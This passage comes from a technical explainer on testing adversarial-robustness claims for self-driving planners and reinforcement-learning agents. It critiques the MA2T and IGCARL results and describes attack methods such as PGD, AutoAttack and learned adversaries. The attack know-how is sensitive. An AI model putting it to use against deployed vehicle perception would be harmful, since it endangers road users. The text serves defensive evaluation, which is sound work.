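| A black-box attack does more harm than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has more information | The two attacks have different objectives |
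| An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails | The attacker could erase the image | The planner drives from its speed reading and ignores the cameras |
| Random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss | Gradients should lead to them | The gradient attack takes too few steps |
| A larger budget does no more harm | It includes every smaller perturbation | The developers trained a separate policy for each budget |

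A defense that shows none of the five signs may still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents a case of masked gradients that these signs do not reveal.

### A checking procedure

The test should match the threat model for which robustness is claimed, such as the one already written down for the shuttle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that resisting an attacker who does not know about the defense is the bare minimum. They also note that a successful attack outside the stated perturbation budget may reveal a limitation but does not disprove the claim.

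The attack should then target the final driving output. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found evaluations whose loss was such a poor stand-in for success that even a perfect search could have failed. For the shuttle, a consistent loss is the sideways displacement after three seconds. With N = 30 commands, Δt = 0.1 seconds apart, and a commanded curvature κ, it is approximately

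$$J(\delta) = v^2\,\Delta t^2 \sum_{t=1}^{N} \Big(N - t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\big[\kappa(x_t + \delta_t) - \kappa(x_t)\big]$$

The attacker searches once for the largest J and once for the most negative J. An error in the first command moves the shuttle 59 times as far as the same error in the last, because the shuttle has longer to drift, but mean squared steering error weights both equally. J is still an open-loop measure because it uses recorded images.

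Next, the tester increases the number of steps and random restarts until the policy's result stops getting worse. DERAIL caused nearly twice as many collisions with fifty steps as with five, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Restarts help when the gradient is uninformative. In the rounding example, a random start lands above 22.5 meters one time in four, so five restarts find the failure 76% of the time and twenty almost always find it.

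For each scene, the tester should keep the largest error that any attack causes, rather than report the average error of the strongest single attack. Suppose attack A causes errors of 2 m and 1 m in two scenes, and attack B causes 1 m and 2 m. Each averages 1.5 m, but an attacker who can choose between them for each scene causes 2 m in both. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), applies this rule to four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with losses defined on class scores. A planner that outputs a path has no such scores, so developers have to replace these losses, and the modified version is no longer the standard test.

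The budget sweep should continue well past the claimed budget. At 128 grey levels, an attacker can turn every camera image into the same uniform grey, and a policy that relies on the cameras cannot then follow a bend. If the policy still does well on bends, either the attack is failing or the policy gets its information elsewhere, as one version of VAD did when it planned nearly the same paths from blank images.

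Transferred and gradient-free attacks provide a cross-check on the white-box attack. In a transferred attack, the tester computes perturbations on an ordinary network trained on the same drives and applies them to the policy. In a gradient-free attack, the tester searches for perturbations using only the policy's outputs. If either does more harm than the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs fixing. Random noise alone is a weak test. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a one-in-a-billion failure.

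The attack must also account for everything between the camera and the steering. Against randomized smoothing, it averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Against a detector, it must mislead the policy without triggering the alarm. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adaptive attackers evaded all ten detection methods in one early study. Sahu and colleagues left testing their own detector against adaptive attacks to future work. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting an attack to a defense cannot be automated, and that reusing an attack designed for another defense is a common mistake.

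*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) tests its defense against a fuller set of attacks: PGD with 20 and 100 steps, random search, transferred adversarial images, an attack that searches for small successful perturbations, and an attack designed for its own training method.

The last test is in closed loop, with the attack recomputed from the car's current sensor input. A simulator can pause while the attack runs, so even a slow attack can be used. The ordinary policy should face an equally strong attack on the same routes, computed for its own weights.

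### MA2T's tables

The table, taken from the MA2T paper, gives VAD's average L2 error in meters. MI-FGSM is a multi-step attack with momentum. In the last three rows, the attack images come from a different model.

| Attack | Original VAD | VAD after MA2T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| MI-FGSM | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.24 |
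| Transferred from the original VAD | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Transferred from adversarially trained VAD | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Transferred from UniAD | 0.76 | 0.72 |

After MA2T training, VAD's planning error is lower under PGD (0.89 m) than with no attack (1.08 m). An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case error is at least 1.08 m if that figure is correct. The 0.89 m result is therefore weak evidence of how VAD would perform against a competent attacker.

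PGD also harmed the original VAD less than FGSM did, although that model had no defense to mask its gradients. This suggests that the attack itself is weak. Zhang and colleagues appear to attack the total loss, since they present attacking the planning loss as a separate experiment. An attack on the total loss can mostly increase the tracking loss, as in the three-pixel example, and may even improve the path. The attacks also took only five steps.

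MA2T's low errors under attack may have an explanation other than robustness. The method trains on perturbed inputs, so the planner may have come to rely on the noise and may plan worse on clean images.

The clean error of 1.08 m could also be a mistake. Images transferred from the original VAD or from UniAD changed the error by at most 1 cm from its clean value for the four other training methods, but reduced it by 35 and 36 cm for MA2T. If the true clean error were about 0.72 m, every row in the table would make sense. MA2T would then have barely worsened VAD's clean planning, and the break-even shares calculated for VAD would be far too high. Repeating the clean test and running another with random noise would help separate these explanations.

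UniAD's results look more normal because stronger attacks did more harm. After training, its error was 1.28 m with no attack, 1.62 m under FGSM, 1.72 m under PGD and 1.78 m under AutoAttack.

### The 0.2 budget

Zhang and colleagues set the l-infinity test budget at 0.2, which they describe as common practice on the ImageNet image collection, but they give no unit. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.2 is 51 grey levels, more than six times the 0.031 that Athalye and colleagues used. If the budget applies after a common normalization step that divides pixel values by about 58 grey levels, it is about 12 levels. On a scale from 0 to 255, it is a fifth of one level, which rounding the camera image to whole numbers would erase.

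The paper's other two budgets, 240 for l1 and 288,000 for l2, seem to be swapped. A nuScenes image has 1,600 × 900 = 1.44 million pixels, and a change of 0.2 in one value per pixel gives an l1 norm of 288,000 and an l2 norm of 240. If the mistake is only in the text, it does not affect the results. If the code used the printed numbers, the results would be a clear sign that the l2 attack was failing. It was practically unlimited but raised the original UniAD's error only to 1.62 m, while the l-infinity attack raised it to 2.43 m.

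### Attacks designed for MA2T

The MA2T paper also tests three adaptive attacks, which add noise to the input of every module, with a budget of 0.2 each and five steps. The first increases the total loss, as in training. The second uses each module's noise to increase the loss of the nearest task. The third, the plan-targeted attack, uses all the noise to increase the planning loss.

The plan-targeted attack did the most harm. Adversarial training reduced UniAD's average error over three seconds under this attack by 3.49 m (58%), from about 6.0 m to about 2.5 m. The remaining error is about as large as the 2.43 m that ordinary PGD caused in the undefended UniAD, and it is more than half the width of a typical lane.

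The stronger attack makes MA2T look more worthwhile. MA2T gains 3.49 m under this attack and loses 0.20 m on clean inputs, so it breaks even when about 5% of cases are attacked (0.20/3.69), compared with 22% under PGD. However, this attack requires access to the features inside the planner.

These tests leave out the most relevant attack, which would change only the camera images, target the planning loss and take many steps. Even an attack with access to every module may not find the worst perturbation in five steps.

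The closed-loop test used a much weaker attack, a single universal pattern computed from images recorded in CARLA. One of its results also looks like a copying error. After training, UniAD succeeded in 27.41% of the emergency-braking tests under attack, nearly twice the original model's 14.54% without an attack, and its traffic-sign score is also exactly 27.41%.

### IGCARL's rising success rate

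IGCARL succeeded in 74.5% of episodes at ε = 0.03 and 87.2% at ε = 0.05. An adversary with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so the same agent cannot really be safer at 0.05. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise, because the reported spread in these rates is under 2 percentage points. DARRL's success rate rises similarly, but this is weaker evidence because its rate at 0.03 has a spread of 23 percentage points.

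The success rates of PPO, SAC, SAC with a collision limit and FNI, which all train without an attacker, fell as the budget grew. Only the two adversarially trained agents clearly improved. One possible innocent explanation is that Fan and colleagues may have retrained those two for each budget, so the agent tested at 0.05 would be a different and possibly more robust one. The paper does not say whether they did.

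If the same agent faced all three budgets, the adversary at 0.05 was not the strongest available, which can happen when a single training run ends with a poor strategy. The true success rates at 0.05 would then be at most 74.5% for IGCARL and 57.3% for DARRL. Both methods would be less robust than they appear, though IGCARL's lead would shrink only from 19 points to 17 if these limits were the true rates.

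Testing every adversary against every agent would help settle whether the robustness is real. With three adversaries and three agents, there are nine combinations. Running 200 episodes of each would take at most 54,000 driving steps in total, fewer than a single training run.

Fan and colleagues ran two further checks, but neither measured crashes, so they do not settle whether the robustness is real. One was the gradient test in which TD3 looked stable. The other added random noise of size 0.05, which changed IGCARL's actions by at most 0.15 and occasionally changed DARRL's by more than 0.2.

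### Learned adversaries against published agents

Independent researchers have retested robust reinforcement learning agents outside driving. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, attacked publicly released agents for simulated robots, including those trained with SA-PPO and ATLA. Their adversary, IMAP, has access to the robot's state but not to the agent's weights or training reward. Its only feedback for learning which small perturbations to add is whether the robot completes its task.

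An adversary that learns from so little feedback can settle on a mediocre attack. IMAP avoids this with an exploration bonus. The bonus takes one of four forms, rewarding the adversary for causing many different states, reaching states it has not caused before, pushing the robot toward a chosen weak state, or behaving differently from its own past versions.

The agents' scores without an attack match those in the 2021 ATLA paper, so these appear to be the same agents. Each cell of the table shows the lowest score under the six attacks in that paper on the left and the lowest score in the 2023 tests on the right.

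| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1,076 / 1,282 | 2,908 / 3,072 | 3,028 / 2,984 | 2,511 / 2,643 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 / 639 | 2,213 / 991 | 2,170 / 1,696 | 33 / 0 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,772 / 1,536 | 3,239 / 2,868 | 4,806 / 4,170 | 3,765 / 2,611 |

Both ATLA agents did worse in the new tests on every robot, while SA-PPO's scores hardly changed. On Ant, the combined agent's lead over SA-PPO falls from 1,254 points to 100 when each agent's score is its lowest across both sets of tests. On Walker2d, SA-PPO moves slightly ahead. A likely reason is that ATLA agents learn to resist one kind of adversary, while the SA penalty limits how much any perturbation can change the action.

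On three robots, the 2021 attacks hurt SA-PPO more than the new attacks did, so a tester needs both sets. The most damaging version of IMAP also varied by agent. On Ant, the weak-state version reduced the combined agent's score to 2,611, while every other attack left it above 3,100. Scores often vary by more than 1,000 points between episodes, and Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker can train several adversaries from different random seeds and use the best one.

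They also reduced the scores of WocaR agents by 54.6% on Hopper, 34.1% on Walker2d and 38.1% on HalfCheetah. The WocaR walking robot had learned to lower its body for stability. An adversary without the exploration bonus failed to make it fall, but IMAP made it lean forward until it fell.

These results matter for IGCARL because its adversary also learns from a rare event, a collision. In a version of the walking task that rewards only the final result, the adversary without the bonus reduced the robot's score from 0.95 to 0.85, while the weak-state version of IMAP reduced it to −0.04. IGCARL's adversary explores by adding randomness to its actions, which may not be enough to find attacks that need a long, specific sequence of false readings. A natural way to retest IGCARL would be to give its adversary an exploration bonus.

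### Independent tests of driving defenses

No independent team appears to have retested MA2T or IGCARL. The closest study of the planners that MA2T defends is *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), which placed UniAD and VAD among hostile vehicles in more than 500 recorded driving segments. Both planners performed notably worse when other vehicles cut in, braked suddenly or crossed their path. But the study used the officially released models, without adversarial training, and added no adversarial noise to their camera images.

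DARRL comes closest to having an outside test. Fan and colleagues attacked it with an adversary that plans ahead, but they were presenting a competing method and had reimplemented the baselines themselves, so the test was not fully independent.

Outside researchers need access to the defended model to test it. Tramèr and colleagues retested defenses whose developers had all either published the code or supplied it on request. For MA2T, a useful release would include the planners' weights before and after training, the attack code, and the scale on which the 0.2 budget applies.
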